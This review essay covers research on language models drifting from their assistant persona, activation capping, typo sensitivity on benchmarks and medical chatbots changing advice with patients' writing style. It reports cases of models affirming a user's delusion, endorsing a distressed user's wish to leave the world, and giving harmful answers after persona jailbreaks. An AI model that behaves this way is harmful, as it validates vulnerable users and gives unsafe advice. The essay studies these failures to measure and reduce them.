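To study drift without steering, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. They used three models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so that the result would not depend on the habits of one simulated user. The conversations were about coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, or philosophical questions about AI, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The model under test had no system prompt.

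The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They ended up much further from the assistant persona in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, none of whom attempted a jailbreak.

The researchers also grouped individual user messages by meaning, to see which kinds came just before a high or low projection.

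| Messages followed by a high projection | Messages followed by a low projection |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

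For example, a user pressures the model to reflect by complaining that it is "still hedging". An example of distress is a user whose hands shook so badly in a pottery class that they couldn't work the clay.

The meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the one before. These figures seem to fit a model that adapts its manner to each message, so that the projection falls over a conversation as the messages become more intimate or insistent. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it suggests a slow slide that continues by itself. The two explanations can't be fully separated, though, since what users write next depends on what the model has just told them.

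A model that has moved away from the assistant persona may stay away partly because it draws on its own earlier replies. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim it was conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the model's stored activations for its past replies, moving them about 15% along the axis. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

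In another small test, Beckmann and Butlin measured the model's position on the axis while it read the user's messages. This position was nearly the same whether or not they had held the model's own replies near the assistant end. They suggest that the axis represents the user at those moments. If so, the same internal direction could represent both the user's manner and the model's persona, which could lead the model to mirror the user's style. But the evidence comes from a single conversation about consciousness, and they did not vary the user's manner separately from the topic.

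### The pull of ordinary tasks

Models can also drift towards the assistant persona. In *Persistent Personas?* (December 2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for practical help in others, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. At ten points, the researchers added test questions to the conversation so far.

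The models gradually lost their assigned characters in both kinds of dialogue, and faster in the practical ones. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished models with a character from those without one fell by 41%. The models also refused more harmful requests as they returned to their default. Larger models stayed in character better, but they lost their characters too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the character description.

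*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports something similar for tone. Over 100 turns, models told to be sarcastic became less hostile and models told to be cold became warmer, in both cases approaching their default manner.

These results are hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona, unless the direction in which the model moves depends on what the user wants. Practical requests would then move a model towards the assistant persona from any starting point, while intimate or probing ones would move it away. One of their case studies fits this explanation. Qwen accepted the role of an information broker who dealt in insider tips, and its projection dropped. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back into the assistant's range. Qwen had complied with unethical requests before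 those questions, but it refused the next one about half the time.

Programming may do less to keep a model in its assistant persona than this suggests. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and AI agents, 48 of them software engineering and most of the others research or manuscript writing. They copied each conversation at various points and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model in a fresh chat might reply that it has no preferences, whereas after a long session it might choose Python. A judge model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. In a later extension to newer models, Opus 5's score dropped the most,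 by 1.20 points, and GPT-6's hardly changed.

The drop usually appeared early and did not keep growing. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the drop doesn't depend on the history of one particular project. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the original manner in nearly all models. It stated that the model was an AI without preferences and gave an example of a terse answer.

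The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was only 0.04 points. Whether naming a favourite language is a lapse is also debatable, since many people would be happy for an assistant to have an opinion about Python. The finding doesn't directly conflict with the earlier result, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked it a personal question afterwards. A model could code as a standard assistant and still answer the personal question more freely.

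### From position to harmful answers

Distance from the assistant persona is not harmful in itself, but it may make harmful answers more likely. To test this, Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various roles, followed each one with 440 different harmful questions, and counted the harmful answers. The projection in the opening exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers (|r| = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role, and models playing demons gave more harmful answers than those playing angels.

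Longer simulated conversations show how this can affect a user. In one, the user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen's projection had fallen a long way by then, and the model assured the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama told a distressed user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and later endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. These are selected examples with invented users, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

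### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant end risks damaging a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when the projection is too low. They call it activation capping, although in practice it sets a floor. If $\tau$ is the floor and $v$ again has length 1, the method replaces the activations $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

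Suppose the projection is 1.2, as in the toy example, and the floor is 2.0. The difference is $-0.8$, which is less than zero, so the formula subtracts $-0.8v$, which adds 0.8 along the axis. The activations $(2, 0)$ become $(2.48, 0.64)$, whose projection is exactly 2.0, and the part of $h$ at right angles to the axis stays the same. If the projection had been 2.5, the minimum would have been zero and the activations would not have changed.

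The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded answers, close to the default assistant's typical value. They had to apply it at several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, using eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80.

With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 50%. Performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with capping, Qwen gave hedged answers about its consciousness, and Llama acknowledged the user's distress and suggested talking to other people.

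This is a good result for such a small intervention, though the reported reduction may be somewhat high. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing many combinations on these same tests, and settings chosen this way tend to do a little worse on new material. The jailbreaks also succeeded so often originally that a 60% cut would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

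Ding and colleagues found that a model's projection can return to normal while its behaviour does not, which is a further reason for caution. They took Qwen 3 32B after part of a long coding session and steered it back towards the assistant end. The projection recovered, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. The experiment steered at only one layer and concerned expressed preferences rather than harm, so it doesn't refute the case for capping.

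### The missing test of typos and slang

Lu and colleagues varied the role, topic and emotional register of a conversation, but did not test typos, slang or non-native grammar. They also did not separate topic from tone. For example, a message about hands shaking in a pottery class differs from a request for a checklist in both topic and tone. A direct test of style would write the same request in tidy and sloppy English, record the activations for each answer and compare the projections. This would take little compute on an open-weight model, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

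*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the closest study, though it compares whole languages. It repeated the procedure in Qwen 3 32B for 31 languages, using translated prompts and a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so random variation is unlikely to explain the low similarity between Swahili and English. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations, and no human checked them.

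They also projected the model's ordinary answers in each language, without role-playing, onto the English axis. These answers tended to fall further from the assistant end in languages with fewer web pages. In all 30 other languages, they fell below the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Capping with that floor would therefore treat a normal answer in Swahili or Spanish as if the model had left its persona.

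One possible reason, which Yoo and colleagues raise but could not test without access to the training data, is that the model learned a somewhat different assistant in each language. Another is that the model is less capable in languages it has seen less of. It played its roles fully in 82% of answers in widely used languages but in only 38% in the rarest group. Misspelt English would pose the same problem, because a lower projection could come from a change of persona or from text that is harder to read.

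## Typos and stray characters in benchmark questions

An oddly written prompt may be harder for a model to read, whether or not it changes the model's persona. Questions with one correct answer are a good way to measure this, because the model's manner doesn't affect its score. Researchers can misspell words in the questions, keep the correct answers the same and count how many more the model gets wrong.

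*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually wide range of changes to questions from eight existing benchmarks. The team, most of whom work at Meta, published the study in March and revised it in October. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

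| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos, missing small words, words split or run together, runs of extra spaces, spaces around punctuation |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

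These changes are meant to be superficial, so the team checked that the questions kept their meaning. A change passed if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to do damage (typos, missing small words, split words and merged words) and found five failures, some of them in phrases such as "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

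This check shows that people could still answer the questions, but the questions may have been harder to read. At the default settings, the typo program misspelt about half of all words, and another program added up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people type like that, and the extra spaces look more like text copied from a badly scanned document.

### How far accuracy fell

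The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are commercial models from 2025, and the other six are open-weight models.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
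| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Because each figure is the worst result in its group, the table overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude's 6.5-point drop came from the runs of extra spaces. Missing small words lowered its score by 4.6 points, typos by 4.3, splitting or merging words by 1.9 each, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. Averaged over all six kinds of word-level noise, the drop is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5, whose worst change was typos. Six benchmarks are also too few for a precise average. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point drop runs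 from about 4 to 17 points.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to limit costs. This weakened the model, which scored below Qwen 3 32B even on clean questions. It was also the only model whose score clearly fell when questions were paraphrased. The others lost about a point at most on their worst paraphrase, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored higher on every paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's rewording may make a question easier by replacing unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, so this result doesn't show that models cope equally well with people's rewording.

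Padding the prompt with five quotation marks at each end halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. The padding left every word intact, so trouble reading the words can't explain the drop. The answer format is a likelier cause, because the scoring program accepted only a letter inside a particular tag. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, the same quotation marks reduced the model's accuracy to 10.7%. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so the model was probably often failing to answer in the required format.

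The models failed differently on programming tasks, where they copied the noise from the prompt into their own code. Word-level noise cut the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 37% to 1% for Qwen 3 32B and from 48% to 2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, where the logic is right but the program can't run. Codex similarly wrote buggier code after buggy examples. In both cases, the models matched the form of the prompt rather than misunderstanding the task.

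People use benchmarks to choose between models, so Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the changes reordered the six open-weight models. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases, but this figure exaggerates the disruption because it counts any swap, even one between two models with almost equal scores. After typos, the correlation between the old and new rankings was still 0.82 (1 would mean the same order). Typos lowered all six models' scores by similar amounts, between 7.1 and 9.3 points. Quotation marks lowered scores by between 4.6 and 21.6 points, depending on the model, and the correlation fell to 0.67.

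### Brittleness

Typos can change which questions a model answers correctly without changing its average accuracy. For example, it may miss ten questions that it used to get right and solve ten that it used to miss. To measure this sensitivity, Romanou and colleagues calculate brittleness, the share of variation in a model's correctness that comes from how a question is written rather than how hard it is.

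Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, $\bar{p}$ its average over all $n$ questions, and score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

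Item difficulty is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. Prompt sensitivity is large when it gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Brittleness is prompt sensitivity divided by the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, brittleness is the sum of prompt sensitivity across the benchmarks divided by the sum of the totals.

Suppose a model sees four questions, each in five wordings.

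| Question | Correct answers out of 5 | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The model gives 11 correct answers out of 20, so $\bar{p} = 0.55$ and the total variance is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. Prompt sensitivity is the average of the last column, 0.10. The remaining 0.1475 is item difficulty. Brittleness is $0.10 / 0.2475$, or about 40%. Questions A and B contribute nothing to prompt sensitivity because the wording never changed the result.

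By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, and a model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same text correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose the model in the example would get question D right about twice in five tries even if the wording never changed. The formula would still count D's 0.24 as prompt sensitivity. Without that 0.24, prompt sensitivity would be 0.04 and brittleness 16%.

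The team reduced this noise for Claude by having it always choose the most probable token, but commercial services can return different answers even then. Running each wording several times would separate the noise from the effect of wording, but would cost several times as much. The measure is too low in one respect, because it doesn't count changes of wording that turn one wrong answer into another.

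Guessing also raises brittleness. A model that guessed on every question would get none consistently right or wrong, so its brittleness would be close to 100%, and correcting the typos in the questions would not help it. Wording accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA. The paper suggests that models now have similar knowledge of this material and differ mainly in how they handle surface noise. That may be true of MMLU, but GPQA's questions are difficult even for specialists, so the smaller models are probably guessing a lot.

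Brittleness also rises when testers choose harsher changes. It is useful for comparing models given the same test, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary typo would lead to a wrong answer.

### What a typo does to the tokens

Typos hurt most models far more than paraphrasing does, although a person would notice a paraphrase more. The likely reason is tokenisation, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, which developers typically build by starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the pieces that most often occur together. Common words end up as single entries, and the model receives each entry's number rather than its letters.

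The word "explains" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. If it is mistyped as "expkains", no single token matches it, and the tokeniser might split it into "exp", "k" and "ains". The model has learned about the "explains" token from millions of sentences, but here it gets three fragments with other associations ("exp" often stands for an exponential function) and has to infer the intended word from the context. A paraphrase, by contrast, consists of familiar tokens.

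Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Their typos were much lighter than those in *Brittlebench*, with one wrong letter in one word out of ten. Some came from hitting a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", and others from swapping two letters, as in "meltde" for "melted". For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact.

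On GSM8K, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but scored 84.0% with fillers. Across four models of similar size and four benchmarks, fillers at this rate never lowered accuracy by two percentage points or more. Accuracy fell further as typos became more frequent, and with three words in ten affected, the average dropped from 74% to below 40%.

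The filler-word results are also evidence against the idea that sloppy questions lower accuracy by bringing out a careless persona. "Um" makes a question sound at least as casual as a typo does, yet it caused almost no extra mistakes. Errors also rose steadily with the number of typos, which suggests that typos make the text harder to read. Neither result shows how a model behaves in open-ended writing, where it could become more casual without making errors.

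The researchers looked at 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. The model was more likely to get the misspelt version wrong when its words had broken up more, even after accounting for prompt length. But broken words don't fully explain the errors. Imitation scanning errors broke up words more than swapped letters did, yet they did less harm. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on clean GSM8K questions, 91% to 93% with scanning errors, and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors produce familiar pieces. This is plausible because a lot of scanned text is online, but each score comes from only 100 questions.

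Broken words also affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each token. In one GSM8K problem, typos lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, and 67% of the attention went to the damaged fragments. The model answered 4, a number copied from the question, instead of 14.

The researchers then tried to correct four models' internal processing of misspelt GSM8K problems. Restoring the attention pattern from the clean prompt while leaving the broken tokens in place made three models significantly worse. Restoring the tokens' content without the attention pattern clearly helped only one. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. So a model needs both the right word and attention to it, and attending more closely to a garbled word doesn't help.

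The effect of a typo depends mostly on which word it is in. When Zhu and colleagues put typos only in the relevant part of a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by 21 points. The same number of typos in an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Typos in numbers are an extreme case. When characters were swapped, models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved if a swap affected a number, and 33% otherwise. But changing "48" to "84" changes the question, and no reader could recover the original answer, so some of the drop on GSM8K isn't due to a weakness in the models. Romanou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

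Correcting typos before the model answers did not work reliably in tests on Llama 3.1 8B. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos. It lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped, because the jumbled words often matched the wrong dictionary entry. Asking the model to correct the text cut its BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it also rewrote the passage that contained the answer. These failures are one reason to consider training models on misspelt prompts instead.

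### Whether reasoning and size help

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to notice that "expkains" should be "explains". *Brittlebench* includes a test of this with Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, missing small words and extra spaces. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, these changes lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6%, a drop of 2.4 points. Without the reasoning it fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, or 2.8 points. Reasoning thus raised accuracy on clean and damaged questions alike but did little to close the gap between them. (Both drops are smaller than those in the main results, probably because this test pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, and left out answers that the scoring program couldn't read.)

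Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Reasoning seemed to make matters worse.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop with wrong keys (points) | Drop with swapped letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning high | 90.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. This is a guess, because they had only the model's answers as evidence. The gap is also uncertain, because each benchmark supplied only 100 questions and the results were uneven. With wrong keys, reasoning increased the drop on three benchmarks. The largest increase, from 6 points to 23, was on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, reasoning halved the drop from 16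 points to 8. The two studies give no reason to expect reasoning to cancel out the effect of typos, but the evidence that it makes the effect worse is weak.

Typos lower the scores of larger models somewhat less. In *Brittlebench*, they lowered Qwen 3's score by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. The difference was larger on GSM8K in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where wrong keys lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 18 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B by only one. Swapped letters still lowered the larger model's score by 13 points. The two Llama models differ in version as well as size, so size may not explain the whole difference.

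How a model was trained may matter more than its size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting short requests into categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 1.3 points, while its predecessor Qwen 2 7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost 11.7. The researchers generated only one set of typos and tested 500 requests, so another set might change the order. But the differences are too large to be mostly chance, and they appear between models of nearly the same size.

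Some of the losses in *Brittlebench* may come from badly formatted answers. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested seven decision models, with 0.4 billion to 27 billion parameters. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so there is always an answer to score. Delaunay misspelt a fifth of the longer content words and left words such as "not" unchanged. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 11 points, which shows that typos interfere with understanding the question, at least in these models.

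### Lower case and missing punctuation

Many people type without capitals or full stops, and this appears to do less harm than misspelling. When Ganesh and colleagues converted the requests to lower case, accuracy changed by 0.0 points in all 28 models.

The uniform zero probably shows only that the models received the same requests twice. The requests came from *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built for research on voice assistants, and the English examples printed in the paper are already in lower case, such as "what is the temperature in new york". Converting such a sentence to lower case changes nothing, and the models in this test always chose the most probable token, so identical text should produce an identical answer. Removing punctuation changed accuracy by 0.24 points on average, but spoken-style requests contain little punctuation to remove.

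Delaunay's test is more informative, since it used ordinary written sentences. Converting them to lower case and stripping the punctuation shifted accuracy by at most 4 points. A small effect is to be expected, because although "Paris" and "paris" are usually different tokens, people write both often enough for a model to learn that they mean the same thing. Delaunay made both changes at once, so the test can't separate the effect of the missing capitals from that of the missing punctuation.

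## Patient messages with typos, slang and anxious wording

Typos lower benchmark scores mostly by making words harder to recognise. When a patient writes to a chatbot about a rash, the model also has to judge how serious the problem is, and it might treat anxious or careless writing as a sign of how ill the patient is. A wrong judgement can lead someone who needs a doctor to stay at home.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested whether four models changed their advice when patients' messages were rewritten in nine ways.

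### Nine ways to rewrite a message

The messages came from two sources. For the first, GPT-4 invented 61 cancer patients and wrote a short medical record and a question to the oncologist for each. The second was 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. The researchers left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, so that a patient's gender should make no difference to the advice.

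A simple program made five of the alterations. It put typos at 3% of character positions, added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of them, turned full stops into exclamation marks, or changed everything to lower case or to capitals. Llama 3 8B made the other four by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges or adding dramatic language. For example, when a message began "I've developed a rash", the hedged version began "I think I've developed a rash" and the dramatic version began "Oh god". The researchers chose the alterations to resemble particular groups of patients, with typos and stray spaces representing people with limited English or little experience of computers, and hedging representing people with health anxiety.

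The four models were GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a smaller model built for medicine. Each answered every message three times in free text, in the role of a doctor. Llama 3 8B then read the replies and recorded a yes or no to three questions:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come in to be seen?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource?

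All four models are now old (GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024), so the figures below are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would make the same mistakes.

### What the 7 to 9% measures

The university's own article, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (MIT News), reported a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but the paper's figure measures how often the answer to the home-care question changed in either direction.

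Let $T_i$ be a model's answer for the original message $i$ and $T'_i$ its answer for the altered one. The rate of change over $n$ messages is

$$\text{shift rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[T_i \neq T'_i].$$

Some answers change by chance even when the message stays the same, so the researchers ran the original messages again and subtracted the rate of chance changes from the rate they measured for altered messages. For example, if 10 in 100 answers changed on a second run of the same messages and 17 in 100 changed after typos, the study would report 7 percentage points for typos.

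A second measure counts only the changes from advising care to advising the patient to stay at home. A third counts how many of those changes were wrong according to doctors' answers, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. All figures in the table are percentage points above the results of a second run of the original message.

| Alteration | Changed answers on home care | Changes towards staying at home | Wrong changes towards staying at home |
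|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Gourabathina and colleagues summarise the last two columns as increases of about 5 and 4 points, slightly more than the plain averages of the nine rows. The 5-point increase leaves out patients whose advice changed from home to care, so it is not the net rise in advice to stay at home. If the first two columns are both shares of all messages, that net rise was probably only about 2 points. The evidence of reduced care is clearer for visits. On average, the alterations increased changes away from a visit by 3.8 points but all changes in visit advice by only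 2.8 points, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer.

Lower case significantly increased the changes towards staying at home, but typos did not. Nearly all of the extra changes from lower case went that way. If the models were simply having trouble reading, one would expect the reverse, because lower case does little harm on benchmarks. The result fits better with the models treating a casual message as a sign of a minor problem. But capitals and exclamation marks, which normally suggest urgency, also pushed the advice towards staying at home. The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points for most figures in the middle column, so small differences between rows mean little.

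The study also has an unexplained result in its check on randomness. The researchers repeated the test with random word choice switched off and reported that 24% of recommendations changed. They assumed that recommendations for unaltered messages would not change in this setting, but their table lists 24% for those too.

### Women and conversations

The alterations affected women more in some respects. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. (MIT News gives this figure without mentioning the spaces.) With most of the alterations, the models also changed their advice about visits more often for women, and wrongly advised more women than men against coming in. They changed their advice about home care more often for men, but wrongly told more women to stay at home.

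After removing patients' gender from their messages, the researchers asked each model to guess it and found similar gaps between the patients it guessed were men and those it guessed were women. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, which suggests that the models associated something else in the text with women, possibly the writing style or the illness. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action to any of the cancer patients it guessed were female. It may have treated women's cases as less serious, or it may have guessed "male" when a case looked serious. The researchers left this question for later work.

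The conversational tests used 1,333 exam-style cases and asked for a diagnosis. GPT-4 played the patient, and the models received each case as a written description, a single exchange, a longer interview or a summary of that interview. Averaged across seven alterations, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for the written descriptions, 6.9 for the single exchange, 7.6 for the interview and 7.2 for the summary.

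The paper concludes that conversation amplifies the problem, but these four numbers are nearly the same. It contrasts the conversations with the patient messages, where overall accuracy did not change, but those messages involved different cases and a different task. This part of the study also left out hedged and dramatic language because clinicians had written the cases, so it can't show how a model responds to an anxious patient over several turns.

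### Whether clinicians change their minds too

The models' behaviour would look less like a fault if doctors also gave different advice after the same rewrites. The MIT group tested this in a second study, also from June 2025. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) turned 200 cases into 800 texts by changing the gender, style or format. The format changes turned a case description into an interview between two AI agents, or into a summary of such an interview. Three people and four models answered the same three questions about each text. The people, whom the paper calls "clinicians", came from a group of 36 medical students, none of whom saw two versions of the same case.

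*The MedPerturb Dataset* reports that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students, while changes in format affected the students more. After reading AI-written summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often. One likely reason, which the researchers raise, is that the summaries left out or played down clinical details.

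The finding about style depends on an unsuitable measure. The researchers used mutual information, which expresses how much the answer to one version tells you about the answer to the other:

$$MI = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the answers to the original and the altered text. They took a high value to mean stable decisions. But the value also depends on how often someone says yes. A model that says yes to 2% of patients and never changes its mind scores only 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who says yes to half of them and changes one answer in five scores 0.19, and so looks more stable.

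The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, while the students' answers varied more. The models could have scored low on mutual information simply because they gave nearly everyone the same advice. For the format changes, the researchers counted changed answers instead, and a model that always gives the same advice looks very stable on that measure. Both results could therefore come from the lack of variety in the models' answers, so the study doesn't settle whether clinicians are steadier.

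A follow-up from September 2026, *Sense and Sensitivity*, is more convincing. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five models. GPT-4o rewrote the cases and was instructed to add at most one or two hedges or intensifiers to a sentence. Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician saw the same case twice. The physicians' majority verdict on the original text was taken as the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the Reddit posts, averaged over the three questions.

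| Reader | Original (%) | Dramatic (%) | Hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

Physicians' answers changed somewhat when the style changed, but most of the models' answers changed more. The physicians' drop in accuracy is probably overstated, because their own votes on the original text defined the correct answers, which raised their score on that text. Dramatic wording lowered Llama's accuracy by about as much as the physicians', and MedGemma's by only slightly more, although MedGemma started from a much lower score.

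The physicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of the tone rewrites, depending on the question. Some of those rewrites may have changed the message's medical meaning, but much of the change in verdicts probably came from different physicians reading each version. The verdict changed about as often (10% to 23%) when a rewrite changed or removed the patient's gender, which should have been irrelevant in these cases.

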